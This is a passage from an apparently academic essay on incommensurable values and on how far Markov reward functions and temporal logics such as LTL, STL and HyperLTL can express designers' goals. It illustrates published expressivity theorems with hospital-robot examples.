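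In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, Lederman (2023) proposes Negative Dominance, the axiom that one lottery is better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. Complete preferences that follow expected utility theory always satisfy it. Lederman proves that if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of options, the axiom conflicts with Independence. Anyone who accepts such preferences must therefore reject one of the two axioms, and Lederman develops a theory that rejects Independence.

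Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, use the axiom to argue against gaps in value themselves. Their argument can be put in terms of two people, Ana and Ben, for each of whom Law and Music are unranked. One lottery gives both of them Law if a coin lands heads and both of them Music if it lands tails. The other gives Ana Law+ and Ben Music on heads, and Ana Music and Ben Law on tails. Ben's chances are the same in both lotteries and Ana's are better in the second, so the second seems better overall. But between any outcome of the first lottery and any outcome of the second, at least one person switches between Music and either Law or Law+, so no outcome of the second is better than any outcome of the first. By Negative Dominance, the second lottery isn't better. Given some modest further assumptions, the way to avoid the contradiction without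 giving up Negative Dominance or the principle that made the second lottery seem better is to deny that the careers were unranked.

A defender of gaps can reject Negative Dominance. The coin toss between Law and Music offers an average of 5 units of each good, while teaching offers only 4.9, so the toss is better on both goods before the coin lands. But anyone who accepts the toss for that reason knows they will end up with a career no better than teaching. This seems a more serious problem than any the money pump raises, because no policy about past choices removes it.

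### Rates that people reveal and rates that values support

A more everyday objection is that nobody can avoid trading values off, so in practice nobody can leave options unranked. A commenter on McCay's *Apples, Oranges, and AGI*, an online essay about incommensurability and AI safety, argues that every action has some probability of trading one incommensurable value against another, so anyone who took incommensurability seriously would be unable to act.

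This is right about an extreme view, on which no gain in security could ever make up for any loss of creative satisfaction. Suppose Law+ now carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of duller work, which would cut its creative satisfaction from 2 to 1. On the extreme view, Law+ would no longer be better than Law, and similar risks would leave almost every pair of real options unranked. But if the weights range from 0.4 to 0.6, Law+ remains better by at least 0.199 at every weight in the range. A range of weights still settles most choices involving small risks, and a narrower range leaves fewer pairs unranked.

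The commenter also argues that even a small credence in commensurability should decide what to do, because incommensurability gives no reason to act either way. But with a range of weights, incommensurability often does give reasons, as the example shows. And someone can be fairly confident that some rate exists without knowing which rate to use.

One version of the objection is that people's choices reveal the rate at which they trade one value for another, whatever they say about their values. But a single choice reveals very little. If someone takes Music over Law+ and is maximising a weighted sum, the weight on security is at most 0.48. If the same person takes Law over Music on another day, the weight is at least 0.5. No single weight fits both choices. An economist could say that the person's tastes changed or that they made a mistake, but an unranked pair explains the choices equally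 well. Thornley distinguishes unranked pairs from indifference with the small-improvement test, using an extra dollar as the improvement.

Even perfectly consistent choices don't show whether the values involved support the exchange rate a policy uses. A transplant network that uses λ = 0.01 in the liver formula treats one point of urgency as worth 100 nautical miles. Anyone could infer the same rate from its decisions if the officials had picked it by tossing a coin. Urgency and distance support that specific rate only if a network that used 90 miles instead would be making a mistake. If neither figure would be a mistake, the values support at most a range of rates, and the officials chose one within it.

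If the ignorance account is true, one of those figures could be exactly right without anyone knowing it, and a single formula could be correct. The officials would be estimating, and better evidence could show that they were wrong. On Raz's account, a single formula adds a ranking that the values don't contain. On Chang's it adds a commitment, and on Broome's it adds a precision that the word "better" doesn't have. Officials may still have good reasons to settle on a number, such as speed or treating patients consistently, but those reasons don't favour 100 miles over 90.

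## What a single reward function can and cannot express

The officials in the liver example can score every patient directly, but designers who use reinforcement learning don't score whole policies directly. They choose the number their system receives after each step, and the system learns a policy that maximizes the expected total. Each policy's score is its expected total, so even if some score fits the designers' ranking of policies, there may be no reward function that produces that ranking.

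The standard choice is a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the current step. Later rewards usually count for less, because the system multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1.

### The reward hypothesis

The reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton proposed that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, trace this "reward hypothesis" to 2004. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, made the bolder claim that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise reward. They accept that agents often pursue several objectives, but hold that one reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They regard methods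 built for several objectives as specialised solutions that do not usually generalise.

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that a weighted sum can never select some good compromises and that no single number can represent absolute priority. They also argue that methods for several rewards are more general than methods for one, because they can handle a single reward as well. They add that an agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt almost immediately when its priorities change.

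The last point is a practical advantage that no theorem undermines. The point about generality is weaker than it looks, because a list of rewards does not rank policies without a rule for combining them. If the rule is a weighted sum, a single reward gives the same ranking.

Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology that no single signal could combine pain, which needs an immediate response, with hunger, which can wait for hours or days. But a reward that depended on the state of the animal's body could presumably put pain first whenever it occurred. Differences in timescale do cause a mathematical problem, however. Pitis, Bailey and Ba showed in 2022 that one Markov reward cannot always reproduce the sum of several rewards with different discount factors.

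### One policy or a whole ranking

Whether a single reward is enough depends on what counts as the task. If the task is to follow one particular policy that is deterministic (it never randomises) and stationary (its choice depends only on the current state), a suitable reward always exists. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows this with a simple construction in which the reward is 0 whenever the agent does what the policy would do and −1 whenever it does anything else. Following the policy earns a total of 0, and no other policy can score higher. This holds however many values the designers weighed when they chose the policy.

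The construction only helps designers who already know the best policy. Training also often fails to find the best policy in a complex environment, so Skalse and Abate want the reward to rank the other policies correctly too. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) adopt the same standard for the same reason in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, which compares 17 ways of specifying objectives.

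In the hospital robot example, the staff's favourite policy is to use the short corridor for urgent samples only. If urgent and routine samples are equally common, a penalty of 1 for each departure from that policy gives "always short" and "always long" the same score, although the staff prefer "always short". A better reward gives 9 points for taking an urgent sample down the short corridor and 1 point for taking a routine sample down the long one. For each pair of one urgent and one routine sample, the four policies then earn 10, 9, 1 and 0 points, matching the last column of the earlier table. This Markov reward reproduces the staff's whole ranking and the distances between the policies.

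### The exclusive-or example

Some other rankings of the same four policies cannot be expressed by any Markov reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of trajectories. They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. Their main example is an agent with two states and two actions that must take a different action in each state, which they compare to "exclusive or", the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

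Suppose the hospital laboratory tells urgent samples from routine ones by which door the robot uses, and each corridor leads to a different door. The staff don't mind which corridor the robot uses for which kind of sample, as long as the two kinds go down different corridors. Let a and b be the rewards for taking an urgent sample down the short and the long corridor, and let c and d be the corresponding rewards for a routine sample. Without discounting, which does not affect the result, each policy earns the following for one sample of each kind.

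| Policy | Acceptable? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Short corridor for urgent samples only | Yes | a + d |
| Short corridor for routine samples only | Yes | b + c |
| Always short | No | a + c |
| Always long | No | b + d |

The two acceptable policies together earn a + b + c + d, and so do the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies scored higher than both unacceptable ones, their total would have to be larger, so no choice of a, b, c and d works. Abel and colleagues give "always move in the same direction" on a grid as another task of this type.

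This example involves no conflicting values or unranked options. A score of 1 for acceptable policies and 0 for the others would record the staff's view perfectly. The obstacle is that the reward for one delivery cannot depend on what the robot does with the other kind of sample. If the robot's state includes the corridor it last used for the other kind, the designers can give a point whenever the current corridor is different. Bowling and colleagues report that Abel and others resolved the example this way in a 2022 follow-up paper. This makes the state larger, and Abel and colleagues warn that rewards that depend on the whole history become very hard to learn from as the history gets longer.

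Designers can also use several Markov rewards and require a minimum on each. Suppose one reward counts trips down the short corridor and another counts trips down the long one. If each corridor must account for at least a third of all trips, the two acceptable policies pass and the other two fail. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, some list of Markov rewards can pick out that set.

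Abel and colleagues also found an efficient way to test whether a suitable reward exists. For each policy, the test computes how often the agent can expect to take each action in each state, with later steps discounted. A policy's score is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. Every comparison in the task is then a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and linear programming either finds rewards that satisfy them all or shows that none exist.

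They applied the test to random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions, using 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and these failures became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. People don't choose their goals at random, so these results are weak evidence of how often a real designer would run into the problem. More worryingly, a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know where a system will operate may therefore be unable to write a correct reward.

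### Only weighted sums

Skalse and Abate ask when one reward can replace several. Suppose there are k Markov rewards, R₁ to Rₖ, perhaps one for speed and one for sleep. Each gives a policy π an expected discounted total, written J₁(π) to Jₖ(π). A rule for combining them takes these k totals and ranks all policies, including policies that randomise. Their Theorem 1 states that if any single Markov reward reproduces this ranking, then so does

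R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + … + wₖRₖ(s, a)

for some fixed weights w₁ to wₖ, where s is a state and a is an action.

The proof uses the same frequencies as Abel and colleagues' test. A policy's total under any Markov reward is linear in them. The combined ranking depends only on the k separate totals, so two policies that tie on all k must also tie under the single reward. A linear function that never changes unless one of k other linear functions changes is a weighted sum of those functions. (The proof also has to show that the frequencies policies can actually produce fill enough of the space for this step to work.)

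Skalse and Abate point out that the theorem resembles one that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 about groups of people. Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences, and the group's, follow expected utility theory, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. In Theorem 1, rewards take the place of people and trajectories take the place of outcomes. Harsanyi's theorem does not cover this case directly, because there may be infinitely many trajectories and a policy can produce only some of the lotteries over them. Neither theorem determines what the weights should be.

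Theorem 1 excludes several natural ways of combining goals, apart from some special cases.

| Rule | What it means | When one reward is still enough |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute priority | Compare speed only between policies that tie on sleep | The lower-priority rewards never break a tie |
| Best worst case | Judge each policy by its lowest total | The same total is lowest for every policy |
| Thresholds | Count how many targets a policy meets | Every policy meets the same targets |
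| One goal under a constraint | Maximise speed once sleep reaches a set level | Every policy reaches the level, none exceeds it, or both rewards rank policies alike |

The result on absolute priority is consistent with the earlier point that a large enough weight can express such a priority when there are finitely many options. A finite environment has only finitely many deterministic policies, so a large enough weight works for those. But a robot can also take the short corridor with any probability between 0 and 1, so the totals vary continuously and no weight is large enough.

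### Averages and single runs

A numerical example illustrates Vamplew and colleagues' point about compromises. Suppose a robot delivers meals to an east ward and a west ward. It can make 10 deliveries a day if it serves one ward, or 4 to each if it serves both, because crossing the building takes time. The three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), and none of them dominates another.

With a weight of w on the east ward and 1 − w on the west ward, the three policies score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two scores is always at least 5, so the balanced policy never comes first. Negative weights on both wards could put it ahead of the other two, but they would treat meals as harmful, so delivering nothing would score higher still.

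However, the robot could toss a coin every morning and serve only the ward that wins. Each ward would then get 5 deliveries a day on average, more than the 4 it gets under the balanced policy. If only averages matter, the weighted sum correctly ranks the balanced policy lower. The example counts against weighted sums only if both wards need meals every day, since the coin toss leaves one ward with none each day.

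So two managers who both say they care about the worse-off ward may want different things.

- One wants the ward with the lower average to do as well as possible. This is the "best worst case" rule, and it puts the coin toss first, with 5. No weights can do that, because one of the single-ward policies always scores at least as high as the toss.
- The other wants the worse-off ward to do as well as possible each day. The balanced policy then scores 4 and the other three score 0.

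A single reward that depends on the day's deliveries so far can satisfy the second manager. Suppose the robot gets one point for each delivery to whichever ward has received fewer meals that day, and no points for a delivery made when the two are level. The balanced policy then earns 4 points and the others earn none. This is consistent with Theorem 1, which covers only rankings that depend on the policies' average totals.

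### Attitudes to risk

Silver and colleagues' claim about risk has a similar flaw. Skalse and Abate compare a policy that reliably earns 5 points with one that earns 11 points half the time and nothing otherwise. The second has the higher average, 5.5, but a cautious person might prefer the first. Economists usually model such caution with a function that flattens as the total grows, such as the square root. The square root of 5 is about 2.2, while half the square root of 11 is about 1.7, so the safe policy scores higher.

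Skalse and Abate's Theorem 2 shows that no new Markov reward can have totals that are the square roots of the old ones if the discount factor is at least 0.5, as it is in almost all practical uses. If two Markov rewards rank every conceivable trajectory the same way, the totals under one are a positive multiple of the totals under the other, plus a constant. Such a change of scale doesn't make an agent any more cautious. Intuitively, the tenth point adds less to the square root than the first, so the reward for a step would have to depend on how much the agent has already earned.

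Skalse and Abate mention an exception that supports this explanation. If only one path leads to each state, as in a tree, designers can transform the totals however they like, because the state reveals the whole history. They consider this impractical because designers would need to know the environment in detail and the reward would not carry over to another one. Silver and colleagues are therefore right if the reward can depend on the running total, but wrong if the reward is Markov and the environment does not track that total.

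### When a Markov reward is enough

Bowling and colleagues give exact conditions under which a Markov reward is enough. They start from preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. If these preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, every history h has a utility u(h), and designers can reward each step by the amount it adds to that utility. The second manager's reward for meals works this way. But such a reward may require a memory of the whole history so far.

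A fifth axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference, removes the need for memory. It says that putting the same step t in front of two possible futures, A and B, multiplies the difference in utility between them by a factor γ(t) that depends only on that step:

u(t followed by A) − u(t followed by B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

The factor lies between 0 and 1, so a step can make later differences matter less but can never reverse them. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there are a Markov reward r and a discount γ(t) such that

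u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h).

Bowling and colleagues build on two earlier sets of axioms. Silviu Pitis (2019) added requirements to the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and argued that the discount should vary with the state and the action, because a fixed discount cannot capture every preference that seems rational. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) used a simpler condition, that if one future is better than another, it stays better when any given step is added before both. Bowling and colleagues show that, given the other four axioms, this is equivalent to their own condition with γ(t) allowed to exceed 1.

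The exclusive-or task violates the fifth axiom because the robot's earlier step reverses the staff's preference between the same two futures. If the robot has taken an urgent sample down the short corridor, the staff want the next routine sample to go down the long one, but if it has used the long corridor, they want the next routine sample to go down the short one.

A limit on average harm violates Independence instead. Suppose the robot may wake at most 2 patients a night on average. Under plan A it makes 5 deliveries and wakes 1 patient, and under plan B it makes 8 and wakes 3. Plan A is better because B breaks the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides each night whether the robot carries out its plan or stays in its dock. It then averages 2.5 deliveries and 0.5 patients woken under plan A, and 4 deliveries and 1.5 patients woken under plan B. Both plans are now within the limit and B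 results in more deliveries, so the preference has reversed.

Bowling and colleagues think this counts against such limits as statements of a goal. On a night when the robot goes out, it follows a plan that wakes 3 patients, and this is acceptable because the robot might have stayed in its dock. They find it hard to accept that the right behaviour now depends on things that could have happened but didn't. A hospital manager might answer that regulators often set limits on averages, but if the point is to protect the patients on the ward tonight, a limit for each night seems closer to what the manager wants. A single reward can handle a nightly limit if it depends on a running count of the patients woken and includes a fixed penalty once the count exceeds the limit.

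| Goal | Axiom it violates | Would a reward with memory help? |
|---|---|---|
| A ranking with unranked pairs | Completeness | No |
| Absolute priority for one average | Continuity | No |
| The best lowest average | Independence | No |
| Speed within a limit on average harm | Independence and Continuity | No |
| A different corridor for each kind of sample | Temporal γ-Indifference | Yes |
| Meals for both wards every day | Temporal γ-Indifference | Yes |
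| Caution about the total | Temporal γ-Indifference | Yes |

These results explain why researchers who agree on the mathematics disagree about the reward hypothesis. Skalse and Abate titled an earlier workshop paper *The Reward Hypothesis is False* because Markov rewards cannot express many tasks involving several objectives, risk or what an agent could have done. Bowling and colleagues say they neither affirm nor refute the hypothesis, and only state what it requires of goals. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists it among three assumptions the field should relax, and treats reward-maximising agents as an important special case. The hypothesis holds for every goal that satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms if the reward may depend on the whole history. This makes it much more plausible than the workshop paper's title suggests.

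Someone can believe in incommensurable values and still accept all five axioms, as the Markov reward for the hospital staff's ranking shows. But if the designers start with one reward for sleep and another for speed, by Theorem 1 they must trade the two at a constant rate. Staff who mind the fifth woken patient of the night more than the first will need a reward that depends on how many patients have already been woken that night.

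Someone who believes that some options are unranked must reject Completeness. Bowling and colleagues cite Chang on this point when they introduce the axiom. Theorem 1 doesn't cover this case, because Skalse and Abate assume that every rule for combining rewards gives a complete ranking. The small-improvement proof does cover it, and applies to every reward function, no matter how much of the past the reward depends on.

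## What a temporal logic formula can and cannot express

Rewards with memory can handle goals such as meals for both wards every day, but designers must first work out which past events the reward should depend on. Linear temporal logic (LTL) lets them describe acceptable courses of behaviour directly. Computer scientists first used it to check that programs behave correctly. Reinforcement learning researchers later adopted it because reward functions are hard to write, as Yang, Littman and Carbin explain in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021).

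### How to read a formula

Designers build LTL formulas from atomic statements, each of which is either true or false at each step of a trajectory. For the hospital robot, these might be "urgent" (it is carrying an urgent sample), "short" (it is in the short corridor) and "lab" (it is in the laboratory). Designers combine atomic statements with "not", "and", "or" and "if … then" (written →), and with four operators for time.

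| Operator | Symbol | True at a given step if |
|---|---|---|
| next p | X p | p is true one step later |
| always p | G p | p is true then and at every later step |
| eventually p | F p | p is true then or at some later step |
| p until q | p U q | q is true then or later, and p is true at every step before that |

Take the formula

always (urgent → eventually lab).

The formula requires that at every step where the robot is carrying an urgent sample, it is in the laboratory then or at some later step. A robot that never picks up an urgent sample also satisfies the formula.

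The order of the operators changes a formula's meaning. Yang and colleagues express the task of swinging a pendulum upright as "eventually always up", which means the pendulum reaches the top at some point and stays there. "Always eventually up" is weaker, because a pendulum that keeps swinging through the top satisfies it too.

A formula is true or false of a whole trajectory, which is infinite in LTL. A policy's score is the probability that its trajectory satisfies the formula. If the robot meets a deadline with probability 0.9 by taking the lift and 0.95 by taking the ramp, the ramp is better. This score is a single number, so an LTL objective ranks every pair of policies, and the small-improvement proof applies to it as it does to a reward.

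### What formulas add to rewards

Formulas make it easy to specify an order of events. If the robot must visit the disinfection station before entering the laboratory, the designers can write "(not lab) until disinfected". The robot then has to remember whether it has been to the station. Software can supply this memory by translating the formula into an automaton, a simple machine whose state records how much of the formula the trajectory has fulfilled so far.

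A formula can also set a deadline. "Always (urgent → (lab or next lab or next next lab))" requires the robot to reach the laboratory within two steps whenever "urgent" is true. But long deadlines require long formulas. Yang and colleagues point out that "a holds for 100 steps" takes 100 terms.

LTL can also express the exclusive-or task, in which the two kinds of sample must go down different corridors:

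(always (urgent → short) and always (routine → long)) or (always (urgent → long) and always (routine → short))

If samples of both kinds keep arriving, the two acceptable policies score 1 and the other two score 0. Subramani and colleagues prove that LTL can express an ordering of this kind that no Markov reward can express.

Permanent prohibitions separate LTL from discounted rewards more sharply, because adding a memory does not help. Suppose a robot waits outside the isolation ward, enters with probability α at each step, and can never leave once inside. Under the formula "always (not isolation)", it scores 1 if α is zero and 0 if α is any larger, because it is then certain to enter eventually.

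No discounted reward can rank the robot that never enters above all the others and leave the others tied. With a reward of 1 for each step outside and a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that never enters earns 100 and a robot with α = 0.001 earns about 90.9. As α shrinks, the total climbs smoothly towards 100. Subramani and colleagues prove that the same thing happens with every Markov reward and every reward machine, which is a reward with finite memory.

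It's debatable whether this is an advantage. The formula gives the same score to a robot that runs a tiny risk at each step and to one that drives straight into the ward. If every available policy carries a risk of at least one in a million at each step, as is probably true of any real machine, all policies score 0. Adding a time limit makes the scores differ again. Over 1,000 steps, a robot with α = 0.001 stays out of the ward with probability 0.37, and one with α = 0.0001 does so with probability 0.90.

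### Only two truth values

In a deterministic environment, each deterministic policy produces exactly one trajectory, so it scores either 1 or 0. Subramani and colleagues conclude that no formula can strictly order three such policies. If A ranked above B and B above C, B would have to score both 0 and 1. A Markov reward can order the three policies by giving them 1, 0 and −1 points per step.

No formula can therefore reproduce the hospital staff's ranking of the robot's four policies if the samples arrive in a fixed order. If they arrive at random, a formula can, but only in a contrived way. Suppose each sample is equally likely to be urgent or routine, and the formula requires that either the first sample is urgent and takes the short corridor, or the first three samples are all routine and the first of them takes the long corridor. The staff's favourite policy satisfies this with probability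 0.625, "always short" with 0.5, "always long" with 0.125 and the remaining policy with 0, which matches the staff's ranking. But the formula's weights come from the probabilities of different samples arriving, and it ignores everything after the third sample.

Because a formula is either true or false, it can also stop guiding the system after a single failure. Once the robot has woken one patient, "always (not wake)" is false of the whole trajectory, and waking twenty more patients cannot lower the score further.

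Conflicting demands make this worse. Suppose the short corridor always wakes someone, and the hospital asks for both "always (urgent → short)" and "always (not wake)". If an urgent sample is certain to arrive, no trajectory satisfies both, so every policy scores 0 and the policy the staff like most ties with the one they like least. The designers can't tell from the score that two values conflict, because a policy that is bad at a feasible task can also score 0.

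Software that checks formulas for contradictions would not catch this conflict either, because the two demands are consistent in a hospital with no urgent samples. The conflict comes from the building and the workload. To detect it, the designers would have to calculate the best achievable probability in a model of this hospital.

A weighted sum of penalties would at least rank the policies, even if its trade-off rate was wrong. Some researchers add weights to temporal logic for this reason. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, reports that Kasenberg and Scheutz resolve conflicts between LTL norms by weighting them. Designers can also rank their formulas by importance. Either way, they have to decide how the values compare, which they could avoid with a plain conjunction.

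### Every second step

Some simple rules have no LTL formula at all. Suppose the robot must test its brakes at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, and may do as it likes at the steps in between. An obvious attempt is

test and always (test → next next test).

This is too strict, because a single extra test at step 3 would require the robot to test at every later odd step.

Pierre Wolper proved in 1983 that no linear temporal logic formula can express the rule that the robot must test at every even step. His argument uses trajectories in which the robot tests at every step except one. If a formula contains n "next" operators, it has the same truth value on all such trajectories where the missed test comes later than step n. This is because the "next" operators depend only on a fixed number of steps ahead, and the other operators don't distinguish odd steps from even ones. A formula that expressed the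 rule would have to be false when the missed test falls on an even step and true when it falls on an odd one.

As with many Markov rewards, the remedy is to give the system more memory. If the designers add an atomic statement "even" that switches between true and false at each step, "always (even → test)" expresses the rule. This limit is therefore more a nuisance than a serious obstacle to writing down what people value.

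### What the robot could have done

"You should always be able to return to the start" is a different kind of requirement, because a robot can satisfy it without ever returning. If a robot drives into a storeroom and stays there, its trajectory is the same whether the door behind it locks or stays open. Every LTL formula about the robot's position and actions therefore has the same truth value in both cases, even though the robot could go back only if the door stays open.

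Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal, meaning that they concern what is possible and not only what happens. They compare this to the difference between "nothing can travel faster than light" and "nothing travels faster than light". Modal requirements can make a system more robust. If engineers train a robot in a simulation that may underestimate risk, telling it to avoid places from which it could quickly get into danger is probably safer than telling it only to avoid danger.

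Branching-time logics can express many requirements of this kind. LTL describes one trajectory, while a logic such as computation tree logic (CTL) describes the tree of possible continuations. In CTL, the requirement is that at every step of every path, some continuation leads back to the start. The possible continuations must depend on the actions open to the robot, because once a policy has settled what the robot will do, only one path may remain.

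Ordinary rewards have the same weakness as LTL. Skalse and Abate prove that in any one known environment, some reward ranks policies the same way as the modal task. The designers could, for example, list every state from which the robot cannot return and penalise entering it. But no single reward works in all environments, unless the task doesn't actually depend on what is possible. An LTL formula can use the same kind of list, with "can return" as an atomic statement. Someone still has to work out in which states that statement is true, and Skalse and Abate object that this defeats the purpose of training a system for an environment nobody has mapped.

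### Equal treatment

Fairness often requires comparing what happened to one person with what would have happened to another. Suppose a hospital wants its robot to use the same corridor for private and public patients, and each trajectory covers a single delivery, equally likely to be for either group. Always using the short corridor is fair, as is always using the long one, but using the short corridor for only one group is unfair.

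No formula can separate the fair policies from the unfair ones. For both fair policies to score 1, the formula must be true of all four combinations of patient and corridor. But then the unfair policies score 1 as well, since each of their trajectories also occurs under one of the fair policies.

In 2010, Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider called requirements of this kind hyperproperties. A hyperproperty classifies whole sets of trajectories as acceptable or unacceptable, rather than single trajectories as an LTL formula does. Their examples came mainly from computer security, where a system keeps a secret only if an observer would see the same thing whatever the secret was. A later logic, HyperLTL, adds phrases such as "for every pair of trajectories" to LTL.

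A reward with memory cannot express equal treatment across separate trajectories either, because this requirement violates Independence. As in the exclusive-or task, where memory does help, the problem has nothing to do with incommensurability. If each trajectory covers a whole day with patients of both kinds, a formula like the one for the exclusive-or task can express the requirement.

### Graded truth

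Graded temporal logics replace "true" and "false" with a number. The best known is signal temporal logic (STL), which describes quantities that vary continuously, such as speed or distance. Subramani and colleagues treat it as equivalent to LTL when time and the environment are discrete. This equivalence can hold only for STL's true-or-false version, because the graded version also measures by how much a trajectory satisfies or violates a formula.

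This measure is called the margin. If the robot must stay at least 1 metre from the beds and is 1.5 metres away, its margin is 0.5. At 0.7 metres, the margin is −0.3. "Always" takes the lowest margin over time, and "eventually" takes the highest. "And" takes the lower of its parts' margins, and "or" takes the higher.

Margins solve some of the problems with two truth values. They can strictly order any number of policies. When demands conflict, every policy has a negative margin, but the system can still look for the one that violates the demands least.

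The compromise it finds depends on the units. For example, the robot might have to choose between two routes when it must keep its distance from the beds and meet a deadline.

| Route | Spare distance | Spare time | Score in metres and minutes | Score in centimetres and minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the beds | 0.5 m | 2 min | 0.5 | 2 |
| Further out | 0.8 m | 0.6 min | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The route further out is better if distance is measured in metres, but switching to centimetres makes the route near the beds better. A spare minute counts for as much as a spare metre in the first case and a spare centimetre in the second, so the unit acts as a trade-off rate. It differs from the weights in a sum because extra time can't make up for lost distance once distance is the smaller margin.

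Engineers can remove the units by dividing each margin by a typical or maximum value, but those values then set the exchange rate between the margins. A designer who would hesitate to say how many centimetres one minute is worth may have set that rate by accident when choosing units.

Averaging margins can also favor a policy that breaks the rule over one that never does. Suppose one policy has a margin of 10 on half its trajectories and −1 on the rest, while another always has a margin of 1. The first has the higher average, 4.5, but breaks the rule half the time. The second ranks higher when policies are scored by their probability of satisfying the original formula.

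### Laws with exceptions

Many values that designers want a system to respect are stated as legal or moral norms, and researchers disagree about whether temporal logic can express them. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argued that LTL might not be suitable for real-life norms. The page for a later talk, ACSW's *Professor Guido Governatori*, contains the stronger claim that temporal logic either misses some aspects of reasoning about norms or produces results that conflict with the law.

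His example is a privacy law that forbids collecting personal information without a court's authorisation, but destroying the information before anyone looks at it makes up for collecting it illegally. The law also forbids collecting medical information unless collecting personal information is permitted.

Governatori translated this law into LTL and described an organisation that collects both kinds of information without authorisation and destroys the personal information afterwards. The organisation has clearly broken the rule on medical information but satisfies all of his formulas.

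Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that his translation is at fault. He rendered "collecting is permitted" as "collecting will eventually happen", but people may be permitted to do things they never do. His version of the rule on medical information also stops applying as soon as anyone collects personal information, legally or not.

They offer three formulas of their own, which between them cover every possible trajectory exactly once.

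| Verdict | What the formula requires |
|---|---|
| Fully compliant | At every step, either there is an authorisation or nobody collects any information |
| Weakly compliant | Someone collects personal information without authorisation at least once, destruction follows every time, and nobody collects medical information without authorisation |
| Violating | At some step without authorisation, someone collects medical information, or collects personal information that nobody later destroys |

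This answers Governatori's example. LTL can describe which trajectories comply with the law, and the apparent paradox came from one bad translation. However, the answer took three formulas. Governatori notes that a compensated violation is still legal, though less ideal than no violation. Together with uncompensated violations, that makes three levels, and a single formula can distinguish only two in a deterministic environment.

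The reply also leaves a practical objection unanswered. Alechina and colleagues worked out by hand what the law implies for medical information and then wrote down the result. Neufeld warns that people make mistakes in such translations, and that LTL may not naturally express the reasoning behind a set of norms. She considers LTL ideal for simple safety constraints but less suitable for legal or ethical norms, and cites Governatori and Hashmi for this view.

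One of Neufeld's examples is a traffic law that forbids drivers to proceed at a red light but permits them to turn right if it is safe. Applying it requires further rules, such as that turning right counts as proceeding and that moving within a metre of another object counts as unsafe. An engineer can put these rules into one formula: always, if the light is red and the car proceeds, it is turning right and nothing is within a metre. But if lawmakers add an exception for ambulances, the engineer has to rewrite the formula. In defeasible deontic logic, which Neufeld uses, the engineer can add the exception as a new rule that overrides the old one.

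So the two sides mostly mean different things by "express". Alechina and colleagues show that LTL can pick out the trajectories a law allows. Governatori and Neufeld also want a language that preserves the structure of the law, including its permissions, exceptions and definitions. *Governing Governance* describes temporal deontic logics, which combine the two approaches by adding obligation to the operators for time. They typically state that someone ought to do one thing before another happens.

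### Learning from a formula

Even when a formula expresses exactly what the designers want, a system may be unable to learn to satisfy it reliably. Yang and colleagues study this with a pair of environments that can be pictured as a room with two switches. Each press of one switch has a small probability p of opening the way to the laboratory, and each press of the other has the same probability of dropping the robot into a basement with no exit. Otherwise nothing happens. The goal is "eventually lab", and a robot that keeps pressing the correct switch achieves it with certainty.

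The robot doesn't know which switch is which. Until it has seen one of them do something, it can only guess, and it will be wrong half the time. To keep the risk of learning a bad policy below δ, it needs at least

log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

trials. For a risk of 10%, that is 161 trials if p is one in a hundred and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since the robot doesn't know p, no number of trials is guaranteed to be enough.

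Discounting removes this difficulty. If p is tiny, the robot will probably reach the laboratory so late that the discounted reward for getting there is close to zero, and it loses almost nothing by pressing the wrong switch. By contrast, the formula gives full credit however late the robot arrives.

Yang and colleagues prove that a formula is learnable with this kind of guarantee in every environment exactly when some fixed number of steps is enough to settle whether it is true. A single deadline counted from the start, such as reaching the laboratory within 100 steps, meets this condition. The earlier rule that every urgent sample must arrive within two steps does not, because the robot could break it at any point in the future. "Eventually lab" and "always (not isolation)" also fail the condition. So a system cannot be guaranteed to learn permanent prohibitions, which no discounted reward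 expresses exactly. The team also tested published algorithms with p from 0.1 down to 0.001, and the number of samples needed for a good policy rose steeply as p fell.

Despite the theorem, algorithms with guarantees exist if the designers know the smallest transition probability in the environment. The designers can also change what the operators mean. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) gives each operator a constant probability of expiring at every step, so that a system can learn approximately correct behaviour in finite time. "Always" then means roughly "until some random time", so a prohibition is no longer permanent.

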